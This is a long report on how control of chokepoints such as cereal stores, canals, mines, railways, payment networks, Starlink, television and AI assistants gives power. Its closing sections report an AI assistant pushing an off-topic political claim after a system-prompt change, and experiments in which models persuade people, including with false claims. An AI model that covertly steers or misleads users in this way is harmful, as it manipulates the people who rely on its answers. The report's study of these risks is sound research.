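Mayshar and colleagues tested their theory on 1,248 societies from the *Ethnographic Atlas*, a database that mostly describes them as they were in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. The atlas ranks political hierarchy on five levels, from no authority above the local community to a large state. Societies that relied mainly on cereals ranked 0.7 levels higher on average than the rest.

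That difference doesn't show that cereals cause hierarchy, because rulers may make people grow grain, and people who want to avoid rulers may choose tubers, as Scott's hill peoples did. Mayshar and colleagues therefore used climate to predict which crops people grew. For each place, they estimated the most calories a hectare could yield without irrigation from cereals and from roots or tubers, and took the difference. Using only the variation in crops that this calorie difference predicts, they found that relying on cereals raises a society's level of hierarchy by more than one step, for example from a tribe to a small chiefdom. More productive land had no significant effect once they accounted for cereals.

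The method assumes that a climate favourable to cereals doesn't encourage states in some other way. Tropical disease could undermine this assumption, since tubers grow mainly in the tropics. Mayshar and colleagues allowed for many such factors, including temperature, latitude and population density, and still found the effect, though it was somewhat smaller when they included all of these at once. Places where cereals have a large advantage also tend to have productive land in general. The correlation is almost 0.8, so separating the two explanations depends on the places where cereal advantage and land productivity diverge.

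Much older evidence supports the same conclusion. Mayshar and colleagues divided the Old World into squares of one degree of latitude and longitude and mapped the cities founded before AD 400. Such cities appeared in 21 per cent of squares where wild relatives of cereals grew but wild relatives of roots and tubers did not, and in 1.3 per cent of all other squares. Places with both kinds of plant were no more likely to have cities than places with neither, as one would expect if farmers with a choice prefer food that is hard to take.

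Mayshar and colleagues also used the exchange of crops between the Americas and the rest of the world after 1492, which changed the advantage of cereals by different amounts in different countries. Across 151 present-day countries, hierarchy rose more between the years 1000 and 1950 where that advantage grew more. This should be the best test because it follows the same places over time, but most of the effect appears in the sixteenth century, and by their own account farmers in Europe and Africa took up the American crops only in the seventeenth. European conquest was also changing governments in those years. When they left out colonies and protectorates, the effect shrank by about a third.

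New Guineans took up farming at about the same time as the Egyptians, growing bananas, taro and yams, but they never formed a large state. The sweet potato arrived from America in the seventeenth century and sharply increased food production and population. Larger harvests of these hard-to-store crops led to bigger feasts and more slaughtered pigs but did not produce rulers, and the highlanders remained divided into small warring groups.

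The statistical evidence makes a good case that cereals mattered and fertile land alone did not, but it is weaker on why, as Mayshar and colleagues acknowledge. Rulers can seize grain, but communities can also store it for bad years, and people may want a leader to build the granary and share out its contents. Archaeologists have found a communal storage pit in the Jordan Valley from about 9000 BC, long before any state. Stored grain also attracts bandits, so farmers may welcome a ruler who keeps bandits away. In Mayshar and colleagues' model, even a completely selfish ruler leaves farmers better off than bandits would. We would expect to see a link between grain and hierarchy whether rulers took the grain by force or farmers paid them to guard it.

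### Who needed the canals?

In 1957 the historian Karl Wittfogel argued that farming in dry river valleys required huge irrigation works, that only a strong central authority could build and run them, and that this authority became despotic. In his account, people accept the state because they need its canals, and then cannot escape its rule.

Bentzen, Kaarsen and Wingender (2017) found in *Irrigation and Autocracy* that countries whose agriculture depended on irrigation are about six points less democratic today, on a 21-point scale, than countries that relied on rain. Because an autocratic government might itself build irrigation works, they based their analysis on how much irrigation could raise yields given the local geography, whether or not anyone had built it. They found similar differences between regions of the same country.

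*Irrigation and Autocracy* departs somewhat from Wittfogel's theory by attributing the effect to landed elites in arid areas, who could monopolise water and arable land. Owning the places where water was available would be enough to give those elites power, whoever had dug the canals.

Historians of the ancient world doubt Wittfogel's sequence of events. Critics summarised by Mayshar and colleagues note that local communities built the irrigation works of early civilisations before powerful central states existed, and usually went on managing them. The historian J. G. Manning, quoted in Blattman's *The case against "oriental despotism"*, denies any causal link between controlling irrigation and authoritarian rule in ancient Egypt. Giosan (2025) proposes that tides first watered the fields of southern Mesopotamia and gave its cities their start, and that the large network of river canals came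 later.

Allen and colleagues studied the same region to find out whether its first states arose to serve farmers or to exploit them. Around 2850 BC, a river in what is now southern Iraq burst its banks and changed course, leaving farmers who had watered their fields directly from it in a desert. Allen and colleagues reasoned that an elite seeking taxes would lose interest in this land, because nothing would grow there. But the farmers would now need a long canal, and an authority that could get several communities to build it together. States should therefore appear where the river still flowed if they formed to extract taxes, but where it had gone if they formed to coordinate farmers.

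They divided the region into five-kilometre squares and, over five archaeological periods from 3900 to 2700 BC, compared the squares that lost their river with those whose access to water hadn't changed.

| Outcome | Effect of losing the river | Average over the whole study |
|---|---|---|
| Square belongs to a state | +14 percentage points | 6% |
| Canal within five kilometres | +12 percentage points | 28% |
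| Nearest city has a defensive wall | +11 percentage points | 14% |
| Nearest city has left written tablets, a sign of tribute | +21 percentage points | 19% |
| Palaces, temples and ziggurats in nearest city | +0.44 | 0.70 |

Before they lost the river, the squares had not been developing differently from the others, and the increase came entirely from new states, not from old ones expanding. The effect was concentrated where villages lay in a line that a single canal could serve, and losing the river made no difference where each village would have needed its own canal.

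The hundreds of squares provide fewer independent cases than their number implies, because Allen and colleagues map only five new states inside the study area, all after a single flood. Their measure of tribute is also indirect, since it records only whether archaeologists have found a clay tablet in the nearest city. They have reason to use tablets this way, because officials wrote almost all of them and most record payments or redistribution. But a new government that wrote more down without collecting more tribute would produce the same result.

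A more basic objection is that a far-sighted elite might have wanted to rule this land. It had nothing to tax just after the river left, but a canal would bring back the harvest, and whoever controlled the canal could threaten to cut off the water. That threat would work on farmers whose river had moved 30 or 40 kilometres away, though not on farmers who still lived beside one. Villages along a single canal were well placed to cooperate, but a ruler could also coerce them all at once. The new states, canals and tribute would look much the same whether the states arose from cooperation or coercion.

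The best reason to prefer cooperation is the way these governments worked. Each extended family group, or lineage, had its own head, and the ruler acted as a head of heads. He had no enforceable authority over individuals and relied on the lineages to dig and maintain the canals. Lower-ranking lineage leaders also appear more often in surviving tablets after the river moved. A ruler who depended on so many helpers was in a poor position to extort. But Allen and colleagues note that from about 2000 BC the assemblies disappeared as places of collective decision and slavery became more important. Later governments still built canals where rivers moved away, even after the people who benefited had lost much of their say.

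### Coltan and gold in eastern Congo

Archaeologists cannot ask early rulers or farmers why they acted as they did, so Sánchez de la Sierra (2018), in *On the Origins of the State*, looked for the same process in the present. The government of the Democratic Republic of the Congo has lost control of large areas in the east, where hundreds of armed groups, including national army units acting on their own, tax people and offer protection. In 2017, one group had 2,377 fighters and administrators and collected a monthly tax from 38,480 adults. It also carried out censuses, punished theft and tax evasion, and had its own anthem.

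Sánchez de la Sierra recorded what armed groups did each year in 650 places from 1995 onwards, and studied how the groups responded to two sudden changes in world prices. In 2000, demand for coltan, an ore used in the new PlayStation 2, drove its price from $90 to $590 a kilogram, but the price collapsed at the end of the year. The price of gold rose sharply after 2006, as investors looked for a safe investment. Coltan is bulky, which makes it much harder to hide than the tiny amount of gold a miner produces in a day.

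When the price of coltan rose, armed groups settled at the mines, drove out rivals, protected the miners and taxed the ore as it left. They did this mainly near airports, from which traders could ship the ore abroad. When the price of gold rose, the groups settled instead in the villages where the miners' families lived and spent the money. They couldn't find the gold to tax it, so they sold work permits to miners, taxed each adult and charged people to sell food at the market. These taxes are harder to collect, and the groups set up offices and courts to support them. When coltan prices were high, the groups dismantled such administrations in villages near coltan mines because taxing the ore was easier.

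This is better evidence for appropriability than the ancient cases, because prices set abroad changed the groups' incentives and the response was observable within a few years. It also complicates the theory. Gold is hard to seize, yet it led rulers to build something more like a government, whereas tubers seem to have kept rulers away. This is possibly because miners had to spend their gold in a village, where armed men could tax the spending, while a family that grows cassava can eat it at home. The comparison between coltan and gold is imperfect, since rebel groups and militias led the response to coltan and members of the national army led the response to gold.

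The armed groups were clearly extracting wealth, but Sánchez de la Sierra found that households gained from having a resident group if it was a local militia or part of the Congolese army. They did not gain if the group came from outside. Protection may therefore be worth the taxes even when the protector is armed and sets them itself.

The armed groups refrained from plundering villages as long as they expected to be there the following year. *On the Ends of the State*, by Sánchez de la Sierra, Henn and colleagues, examines villages that armed groups had taxed and protected until an international military operation made regular taxation permanently impossible. The same groups then returned and plundered the villages.

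## What did control of railways, roads and payment networks give their holders?

The armed groups in eastern Congo settled at the coltan mines and taxed the ore as it left. Whoever controls a railway, road or payment network can take a share further along, from the goods or money that other people have to move through it.

### Why networks end up in few hands

Suppose a railway costs 1,000 a month to keep open, plus 1 for every load it carries. With 100 loads, the average cost is 11 per load. If a second railway with the same costs opens alongside and takes half the traffic, the average cost on each line rises to 21. Yet either owner would rather carry a load for 2 than lose it, since carrying it adds only 1 to costs. The two owners will cut prices until one of them fails, unless they agree not to compete.

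Limn's *How pipelines constrict oil flows*, by the historian Christopher Jones, explains that a pipeline is profitable only if it runs nearly full, so most routes can support just one. When an independent company built a short oil pipeline to Buffalo in 1881, John D. Rockefeller of Standard Oil built another next to it and charged very little. The independent company soon sold out to him. He then removed one of the pipelines and raised the rates again.

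Payment and communication networks also become more useful as they grow. Ten banks that can pay one another make 45 pairs, while a hundred make 4,950, so a new network with only ten members is of little use even if its technology is better. Connecting every pair of a hundred banks directly would take 4,950 links, but connecting each bank to a central hub takes only 100. Every bank saves money by using the hub, but the hub's operator can then refuse to carry a bank's messages and may be able to read them.

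### Standard Oil and the railways

In the early 1870s, several American railways competed to carry oil from western Pennsylvania to the coast. Thomas Scott of the Pennsylvania Railroad told a committee of oil producers in 1872 that the railways had undercut one another for years and made no money from it. Their attempts to agree among themselves had always failed, so they wanted an outsider, an "evener", to divide the traffic between them in fixed shares.

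That job was to go to the South Improvement Company, a group of refiners that included Rockefeller's. Crane (2012), in *Were Standard Oil's Railroad Rebates and Drawbacks Cost Justified?*, illustrates the terms with a nominal freight rate of $2.00 a barrel. A member would get back 50 cents on each barrel it shipped and receive another 50 cents, called a drawback, on each barrel an outside refiner shipped. If a member and an outsider shipped equal amounts, the outsider would pay $2.00 a barrel and the member only $1.00. The railways would also have had to send the company daily reports of all oil shipped, with the names of sender and recipient, according to The Observatory's *Cutting to Kill*, a chapter from Ida Tarbell's 1904 history of Standard Oil.

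The contracts never took effect, but Crane thinks the prospect of them was enough to make Standard's competitors in Cleveland give up. The Supreme Court later found that Standard had acquired all but three or four of the city's 35 or 40 refineries in 1871 and 1872. Standard objected that it had made or begun some of these purchases before anyone signed the contracts in January 1872. Crane replies that the railways and refiners had settled the terms in late 1871, and that Rockefeller cited them when he urged other refiners to sell.

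Oil producers learned of the scheme in February 1872, when freight rates jumped. Tarbell, a determined critic of Rockefeller, describes what followed in another chapter, The Observatory's *The Oil War of 1872*. The rate from Warren, Pennsylvania, to New York rose from 87 cents to $2.14. The producers had their own chokepoint, the crude oil. For about forty days they together refused to sell to anyone on a published blacklist, and refineries in Cleveland closed. In late March the railways cancelled the contracts and promised every shipper the same rate.

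Standard was soon paying less than that rate. Seven years later one of Rockefeller's partners produced a contract showing that from April 1872 Standard had paid $1.25 a barrel to ship oil east, when everyone else was supposed to pay $1.50. The producers had won a promise of equal treatment but had no way to see what others were paying.

Later shippers did worse. Werden's *How Chief Justice White Hampered Development of Limiting Principles for Section 2* cites an 1887 court decision about a small refiner whose freight rate was 250 per cent higher than Standard's. The railway paid Standard the whole difference.

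Historians and economists still disagree about whether Standard earned its discounts. Its defenders argue that large, regular shipments saved the railways money. One railway's executives claimed that with sixty cars of oil a day they could run trains carrying only oil and cut the round trip from Cleveland to New York from thirty days to ten. This, they said, would reduce the investment they needed from $900,000 to $300,000. Crane accepts that the savings were real but finds no evidence that the rebates were proportional to them. He also points out that Standard was at first too small to fill sixty cars a day and had to include other refiners' oil.

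The drawbacks are harder to defend. Standard described one of them as payment for storing competitors' oil in its warehouses, but part of the payment was a percentage of the freight charge, which did not depend on how long the oil was stored.

Granitz and Klein (1996) argue in *Monopolization by "Raising Rivals' Costs"* that Standard Oil kept the railways' agreement alive by moving its shipments between lines until each had its agreed share, and that in return the railways helped it buy refineries and keep new ones out. The Cato Institute's *Reappraising Standard Oil* rejects the charge that the South Improvement Company was anticompetitive, and credits the scheme to the Pennsylvania Railroad's president. It may be right about the scheme's origin, which would fit Granitz and Klein's account well, since the railways had the most obvious need for an evener to balance traffic among them.

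Standard Oil had power over railways it did not own because it could move a large part of their oil traffic to a competitor. It used that power to make their tracks a chokepoint for other refiners.

The railways and Standard also influenced legislatures. Tarbell reports that the South Improvement Company's charter passed the Pennsylvania legislature with no recorded vote and no known sponsor, and that the Pennsylvania Railroad had long blocked a law that would have made pipelines easier to build. In *AI Could Be the Railroad of the 21st Century. Brace Yourself* (Thompson, 2025), the historian Richard White says the transcontinental railways created modern political lobbying and, by and large, bought Congress. Their influence had limits. The Pennsylvania legislature repealed the charter within weeks, while the producers kept a thousand men ready to march on the state capital.

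### Are AI companies the new railways?

Several writers have compared today's AI companies with the railways. In *AI’s railroad to corruption*, published in November 2026, Zuckerman cites an estimate by the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh that American spending on AI data centres will reach $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, or 3.63 per cent of GDP a year. Railway building took 2.24 per cent a year from 1870 to 1890. The AI figure is mostly a forecast and covers eight years instead of twenty. Zuckerman's main concern is that AI fortunes will turn into political power, as railway fortunes did. He expects this because only the best-financed companies can afford to train frontier models.

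Wheeler (2026) warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that a railway-style crash could let the dominant companies absorb their rivals unless regulators act first.

The comparison is weakest on finance. The American government backed the transcontinental railways with loans and land grants, and their owners borrowed most of the rest, so many of the railways went bankrupt when business slowed. Thompson noted in November 2025 that the largest technology companies were paying for data centres mainly from their own profits, although borrowing had begun to rise quickly. A company that has spent its own cash can survive a crash that would ruin a borrower. If anything, this difference strengthens Wheeler's argument, because the largest companies are the most likely to survive an AI crash.

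Railways and data centres also differ in how easily customers can switch. A farmer beside the only railway in the county had to use it, but a business can rent computing from a data centre on another continent. Customers are therefore less likely to be tied to an AI company by location than by the quality of its models or a shortage of compute elsewhere. *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*, from CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton, suggests that today's infrastructure owners may be better able to charge for the benefits of their networks than earlier owners were. It describes open-weight models as a possible counterweight, since others could keep building on them even if the boom collapsed.

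The closest parallel to Standard Oil would be an AI developer that bought enough compute to get a discount from the cloud companies and a share of what its competitors paid them. The developer and the cloud companies could keep both arrangements private.

### Living off the road

The rebel group M23 captured the Congolese city of Goma in November 2012. Schouten's *Roadblock Politics* describes how the group set up roadblocks at places that traders, aid convoys and displaced people could not avoid. M23 charged fixed rates by type of vehicle and cargo, and gave receipts. These taxes brought in an estimated $180,000 a month, although the group held little mineral-rich land at the time.

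Schouten spent seven years studying more than 1,000 roadblocks in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and the Central African Republic. He argues that much of the power there comes from the ability to interrupt movement, and that political scientists misread the region because they look for control of territory and population. The power to interrupt movement would help explain why fighting continues in areas with few minerals. Silver (2022), in *Book Review*, adds that multinational companies and aid organisations move goods through subcontractors who deal with the roadblocks. He reads Schouten's book as showing that their claims not to fund rebels are not credible.

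Government agents, however, ran most of the roadblocks in the provinces of North and South Kivu. A 2017 survey, ReliefWeb's *Everything that moves will be taxed*, counted 798 there and found armed groups at only 22 per cent of them. Government agents ran 569, according to The Citizen's *Armed groups in central Africa using roadblocks as funding source*. In the Central African Republic, rebels controlled most roadblocks and collected about six million euros a year.

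Armed groups' share of roadblocks in eastern Congo has probably grown since 2017. IPIS's *Roadblocks in Masisi and Walikale* finds that the army holds 44 per cent of roadblocks in those two territories of North Kivu, and that armed groups' share there is more than double their 2017 share across the whole province.

M23's own accounts show one limit on this kind of power. In a July 2013 memo, its finance chief complained that the activities of two other armed groups were reducing traffic through M23's territory, and therefore its tax revenue. When several groups collect tolls along the same route, each can reduce the others' revenue by deterring traffic.

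Schouten argues more generally that roadblocks can support a ruler only where most wealth comes from trade rather than production, and where nobody controls the whole transport system. In his account, they lost importance in the late nineteenth century, when states and companies began to move goods through narrow, closely guarded channels, and returned after the 1970s as that control weakened. A group can also hold both transport routes and territory. Jamestown Foundation's *M23 Leverages Taxes and Minerals to Sustain DRC Operations* reports that M23 has since taken over the main transport corridors connecting the two Kivus to regional markets, as well as the Rubaya mines, which produce about 15 per cent of the world's coltan.

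### Refusing payments and reading them

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman coined the term "weaponised interdependence" for states' use of such networks against each other. Sahay (2026), in *Seven Kings (with Henry Farrell)*, summarises the idea as the use of centralised architectures to coerce. In their 2019 article, Farrell and Newman distinguished the chokepoint effect, in which a state cuts an adversary off from the hub, from the panopticon effect, in which a state watches what passes through it.

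Their main example is SWIFT, a cooperative based in Belgium that carries payment instructions between more than 11,000 banks and other institutions. It doesn't move the money itself, but a bank without access to it has to arrange foreign payments by slower, less trusted means.

The United States first used SWIFT for surveillance. After the September 2001 attacks, the Treasury subpoenaed records held at SWIFT's American data centre and searched them for evidence of terrorist financing. Newspapers revealed the programme in 2006. European governments objected, but in 2010 the European Union agreed to let it continue under restrictions.

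In March 2012 the EU prohibited SWIFT from serving Iranian banks under EU sanctions, while the US Congress was considering penalties against SWIFT. SWIFT disconnected about thirty banks. Iran's oil exports fell sharply that year, but Europe had also stopped buying Iranian oil and the United States was penalising banks that paid for it, so nobody can say how much of the fall the disconnection caused. Most of the banks returned in 2016, after Iran had agreed to limits on its nuclear programme.

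In March 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the EU removed seven Russian banks from SWIFT. It spared Gazprombank and, until June, Sberbank, the country's largest bank, because European countries were still paying for Russian energy through them. Removing them would have cut off part of the EU's own fuel supply. Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves at about the same time, so the separate effect of removing banks from SWIFT is hard to measure here too.

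Farrell and Newman stress that to exploit a hub, a state needs both the hub on its territory and laws and institutions that can compel the hub's operator to act. The United States could read SWIFT's records because some were in Virginia and the Treasury had the power to demand them. The EU could order SWIFT to disconnect banks because SWIFT was subject to Belgian and EU law, but only if all EU member governments agreed on the sanctions.

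These legal limits do not always hold. The United States withdrew from the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018 and reimposed its own sanctions. SWIFT then suspended some Iranian banks again, although the EU opposed the American policy and no EU law required the suspension. SWIFT's member banks needed access to dollars, and American officials had threatened penalties.

### Starlink in Ukraine

Starlink is a satellite internet service run by SpaceX, which Elon Musk controls. On the day Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, a Russian cyberattack disabled thousands of modems on another satellite network that Ukraine's armed forces used. Two days later a Ukrainian minister publicly asked Musk for help, and SpaceX switched Starlink on over Ukraine within hours. Ukrainian units soon relied on it to direct artillery and drones.

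In September 2022, Elon Musk declined to extend Starlink coverage near Crimea for a Ukrainian drone-boat attack on the Russian fleet. By his own account, he refused an urgent Ukrainian request because he did not want SpaceX to be complicit in a major escalation. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk had stated that he told engineers to turn off coverage there, which left the boats without a connection as they approached the fleet, but Isaacson accepted Musk's correction that the service had never been active in the area. In both versions, Musk decided whether the attack could go ahead as planned.

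In July 2025 Reuters, citing people familiar with the order, reported that Musk had ordered Starlink coverage cut in parts of southern Ukraine, including areas near Kherson, during a Ukrainian counteroffensive in late September 2022. According to the report, troops lost contact with their drones and artillery units had trouble aiming. SpaceX called the report inaccurate but did not say what was wrong with it. The evidence for this order is weaker than for the refusal over Crimea, which Musk confirmed.

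SpaceX's other decisions are better documented. In October 2022 Musk said the company could not pay for Ukraine's service indefinitely, then said it would carry on. In February 2023 its president, Gwynne Shotwell, said it had taken steps to limit the use of Starlink to control drones. The Pentagon signed a contract for the service that year, which gave the American government a formal say in at least part of it, but Ukraine's access remained uncertain. Reuters reported in February 2025 that American negotiators had raised the possibility of cutting off Starlink while pressing Ukraine for a deal on minerals. Musk denied this. The next month he wrote that Ukraine's front line would collapse if he turned Starlink off, then wrote that he would never do so.

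Russian forces had obtained Starlink terminals through intermediaries. In February 2026 SpaceX and Ukraine's defence ministry introduced a register of approved terminals and blocked the rest, which disrupted Russian communications at the front. SpaceX had needed a way to tell the two sides' terminals apart before it could cut off the Russians without also cutting off the Ukrainians.

The refusal over Crimea differed from the removal of Russian banks from SWIFT mainly in who had to agree. One man made the decision on Crimea and the public learned of it a year later, while the SWIFT removal needed the consent of 27 governments and the decision was published.

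### Building around the holder

Using a chokepoint against people gives them a reason to find another route. Independent oilmen who could not get fair railway rates built the Tide-Water, the world's first long-distance pipeline, which ran more than a hundred miles over the Pennsylvania mountains. Standard and its railway allies tore up pipe and bought strips of land to block the way, Limn reports, but oil began to flow in May 1879. Standard then built long-distance pipelines of its own. It had more money than its competitors, and the railways gave it the exclusive right to lay pipe beside their tracks. By 1884 pipelines carried more than three-quarters of American oil, all of it on Rockefeller's terms, and they had given him more power than the railways had.

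Russia began building its own payment messaging system in 2014, when Western politicians first talked of removing it from SWIFT, and China launched a system for payments in its own currency the next year. Neither has come close to replacing SWIFT, but they left Russia somewhat better prepared than Iran had been in 2012. The EU has commissioned a satellite network that would reduce its dependence on Starlink, with full service due around 2030.

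These cases partly support the idea that a chokepoint is most powerful the first time someone uses it. The first use takes the victims by surprise, and they start looking for alternatives at once. But finding them can take a very long time. In 2010 China restricted exports to Japan of rare earths, a group of metals used in electronics and weapons. In 2024 China still controlled more than 85 per cent of the world's processing of heavy rare earths, according to the Modern War Institute at West Point.

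## What does control over information give, and could AI systems become the gateway?

The United States used SWIFT to watch payments as well as to stop them. Control over information can likewise mean control over what people hear, whether they can coordinate with one another, or what rulers know about them. These don't always go together, since a spy can learn a great deal by reading everyone's letters without changing what anyone believes.

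### What people hear

Vladimiro Montesinos ran Peru's secret police in the 1990s and bribed politicians, judges and media owners to keep President Alberto Fujimori in power. He kept receipts, made people sign contracts and filmed the payments, so the bribes are unusually well documented. *How to Subvert Democracy* (McMillan and Zoido, 2004) uses these records to compare how much he paid each group between 1998 and 2000.

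| Whom he bribed | How many he needed | Typical monthly bribe | Monthly total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposition politicians | 10 of 69 | $5,000 to $20,000 | Under $300,000 |
| Judges | 3 of 5 on the Supreme Court | $5,000 to $10,000 | About $250,000, partly a guess |
| Television owners | All the widely watched channels | $500,000 to $1.5 million at the three largest | Over $3 million |

For $500,000 a month, Channel 2 let Montesinos review the news before it aired and promised to show nothing about election candidates without his written approval.

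McMillan and Zoido conclude that television was the strongest check on the government, and they give two reasons why Montesinos paid so much to control it. He could replace a politician who asked for too much, but not a channel, because one popular channel reporting the truth would make the silence of the others useless. Television could also inform the whole country at once. People who know about an abuse may still do nothing if each expects to protest alone, but when they see it on television, they also learn that everyone else has heard about it.

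The formula for the ruler and his soldiers gives a similar result. If a ruler needs any 10 of 69 politicians, each politician's share of the gains is about 0.2 per cent. If he needs all of five channels, each channel's share is about 17 per cent, or 80 times as much. In Peru, the ratio between the bribes was about 100. The match is partly luck, since the calculation assumes that control of Congress and television were worth the same. But the calculation shows that a channel would have cost far more than a politician even if television had mattered no more than Congress. The bribes are therefore better evidence that television was hard to replace than that it was the strongest check.

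Montesinos left one television channel unbribed, a cable outlet called Channel N with only tens of thousands of viewers. He may have thought it harmless or found its owners unwilling to sell. In September 2000, Channel N repeatedly showed a leaked video of him paying an opposition congressman to change sides. The other channels soon showed the video too, despite his threats, and the government collapsed.

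These prices show what Montesinos thought television was worth, but not how much it influenced viewers. German radio offers better evidence of that. *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) compared areas with and without good access to radio. When the democratic government introduced political news that favoured it, support for the Nazis grew more slowly in areas with good access. After Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, his party took over the broadcasts, and radio helped the Nazis in the campaign for that March's election, the last competitive one.

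The democratic government had built a central radio channel to defend itself, but its enemies took control of the channel, which reversed the effect of radio within a few years. Under the dictatorship, radio was most persuasive where antisemitism had a long history, and it backfired where antisemitism had been weak.

### Whether people can act together

A government can let people complain and still stop them from organising. King, Pan and Roberts (2013), in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, found that China's censors did roughly this. The censors mostly read posts by hand after they appeared online, so King and colleagues had a short time to download posts with automated software before the censors reached them. They later checked which ones had disappeared. In the first half of 2011 they collected 3.7 million posts on 85 topics from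 1,382 websites and analysed a random sample of about 127,000.

Censors removed posts about events that might bring people together, such as protests, whether the posts supported the government or attacked it. Even scathing criticism of the government did not make a post more likely to disappear. According to a summary by Lantern, which makes software for avoiding censorship, censorship rose by an average of 27 percentage points during events with potential for collective action, but fell by 1 point during policy events and by 4 points during other news.

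The sample covers only posts that had already passed automatic filters for banned words. It can show what the censors were trying to prevent, but not whether removing posts prevented any protests. *Dilemma of Criticism* contrasts King and colleagues' explanation with Tai's 2014 argument that the Communist Party tends to ban news that directly threatens its legitimacy. The two explanations are hard to separate when the same scandal damages the party's reputation and brings people onto the streets.

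This censorship needed a huge number of people. King and colleagues report that individual websites employed up to 1,000 censors each, and that there were also 20,000 to 50,000 internet police and monitors and an estimated 250,000 to 300,000 "50 cent party members."

### What rulers know

A government that leaves criticism online can also learn where people are unhappy. King and colleagues cite several scholars who think authoritarian governments may welcome small protests for this reason. Without such signals, rulers often know little about the places they govern, which gives local people some leverage.

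Montesinos tapped the telephones of both enemies and allies, and 25 screens in his office showed live pictures from places including the presidential palace, Congress and the courts. His videos of the bribes also protected him, because anyone who turned against him risked exposure. McMillan and Zoido think Fujimori could not dismiss him because the videos could have destroyed the president too. But one of those videos eventually brought both men down.

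Britain had a similar advantage over other governments through the undersea telegraph. By the late nineteenth century its companies dominated the world's cables, many of which came ashore on British territory. In an essay comparing this network with AI, Reddy argues that Britain's position also depended on assets that were hard to copy, such as landing rights, relay stations and repair ships. Britain could favour or hinder messages through routing, prices and censorship without needing a treaty.

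In August 1914, at the start of the First World War, Britain cut Germany's undersea cables. Germany then had to send overseas messages by radio, which anyone with a receiver could pick up, or over routes that Britain could monitor or block. In January 1917 the German foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, offered Mexico an alliance against the United States. His telegram travelled over an American diplomatic cable that passed through Britain, and British codebreakers read it. Britain told the American government about the offer, newspapers published it on 1 March, and the United States entered the war in April.

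Cutting the cables was only one cause of this. Britain also had to break the code, and German submarine attacks had already brought the United States close to war. Still, Germany suffered more from what Britain read than from losing the cables.

### One answer, in private

A newspaper prints the same pages for everyone, so its rivals and critics can see what its readers see. A search engine lists pages from different publishers, so users can notice when the pages disagree. An AI assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini usually writes one answer, and only the person who asked sees it. The company that runs the assistant can change everyone's answers at once by editing the system prompt, instructions that the model receives before each conversation and users don't normally see.

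In May 2025 Grok, the assistant made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began mentioning a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa to people who had asked about baseball or sinus treatments. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) use the episode in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* to illustrate how a company might steer its users. Users noticed quickly because the subject was out of place, but they might not have noticed an assistant that left out one side of an argument.

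Montesinos's network included more than 1,400 people, and any large television channel could have exposed him. But changing an AI assistant's instructions might need the cooperation of only a few employees. By this report's definition, replacing broadcasters and human censors with a single assistant would concentrate power even if the public heard the same things as before.

Private answers also make it harder for people to know what others know. When Channel N showed the video, its viewers could assume that many others were watching. Ten thousand people could each learn of the same scandal from an assistant without knowing that anyone else had. They could still tell one another if they had somewhere to do it.

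An assistant also learns about its users. When Velez and colleagues recruited people to try a new assistant, they asked those who already used AI to have their old assistant summarize their preferences. A company that holds such records for millions of people would know much that Montesinos needed wiretaps to find out, and a government might be able to demand those records.

Whether this makes assistants a chokepoint depends on how much people rely on them. OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users of ChatGPT in October 2025, but most people don't go to an assistant for politics. Anthropic examined 250,000 American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, a few weeks before the midterm elections. According to Velez and colleagues, about 5.75 per cent of the conversations touched on politics, public policy or social issues. About 0.5 per cent concerned elections or voting, and in about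 0.01 per cent the user asked for a recommendation on how to vote. These figures cover one company's users, and people who talk to Grok on a social network may behave differently.

### How persuasive is AI?

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models. In most conversations, the model was told to argue for a particular position. The most advanced models tested moved opinions by about 9 to 12 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group. Talking to a model was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than reading a short message it had written. In a follow-up with one of the models, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect remained after a month.

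*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports on 18,978 text conversations that people had with an AI model or a human. The humans included elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, prepared in advance and could win up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, and AI moved opinions by 4.6 points more.

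The advantage disappeared when AI had to write messages of human length at human speed. It then made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than debaters given extra coaching. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and people whose partner made more false claims were barely more likely to feel lied to.

Most of the effect had faded five to ten months later. The shift in opinion from talking to AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the shift from talking to a human had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero.

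AI can also persuade people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on real petitions and donations with 14,779 British adults. Talking to AI raised the share who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The effect on action was concentrated among people who already supported the cause, and the approaches that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. An assistant's maker might therefore gain more political influence by choosing which supporters to encourage than by converting opponents.

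This influence may not go to the companies that make the models. In the work on human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that if rival campaigns can all use the best AI, power may pass to the suppliers, who decide which positions their models will argue for. But the 2025 experiments show that persuasive ability is fairly easy to copy. Hackenburg and colleagues had a small open-weight model write at least 12 versions of each reply and used another model to pick the one most likely to persuade. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, matching a version of OpenAI's far larger GPT-4o. A rival would find it much harder to replicate an established audience that consults the same assistant every day.

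The same ability can help people correct false beliefs. Across nine trials that Velez and colleagues cite, conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations. Citizens can also ask an assistant to check what a politician or another assistant has told them. But this only helps if the assistant is accurate. In the contest with human experts, some models were more accurate than the humans and others were far less accurate. Since people rarely noticed false claims, a widely trusted fact-checker would be a powerful gateway.

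### What happens in ordinary use

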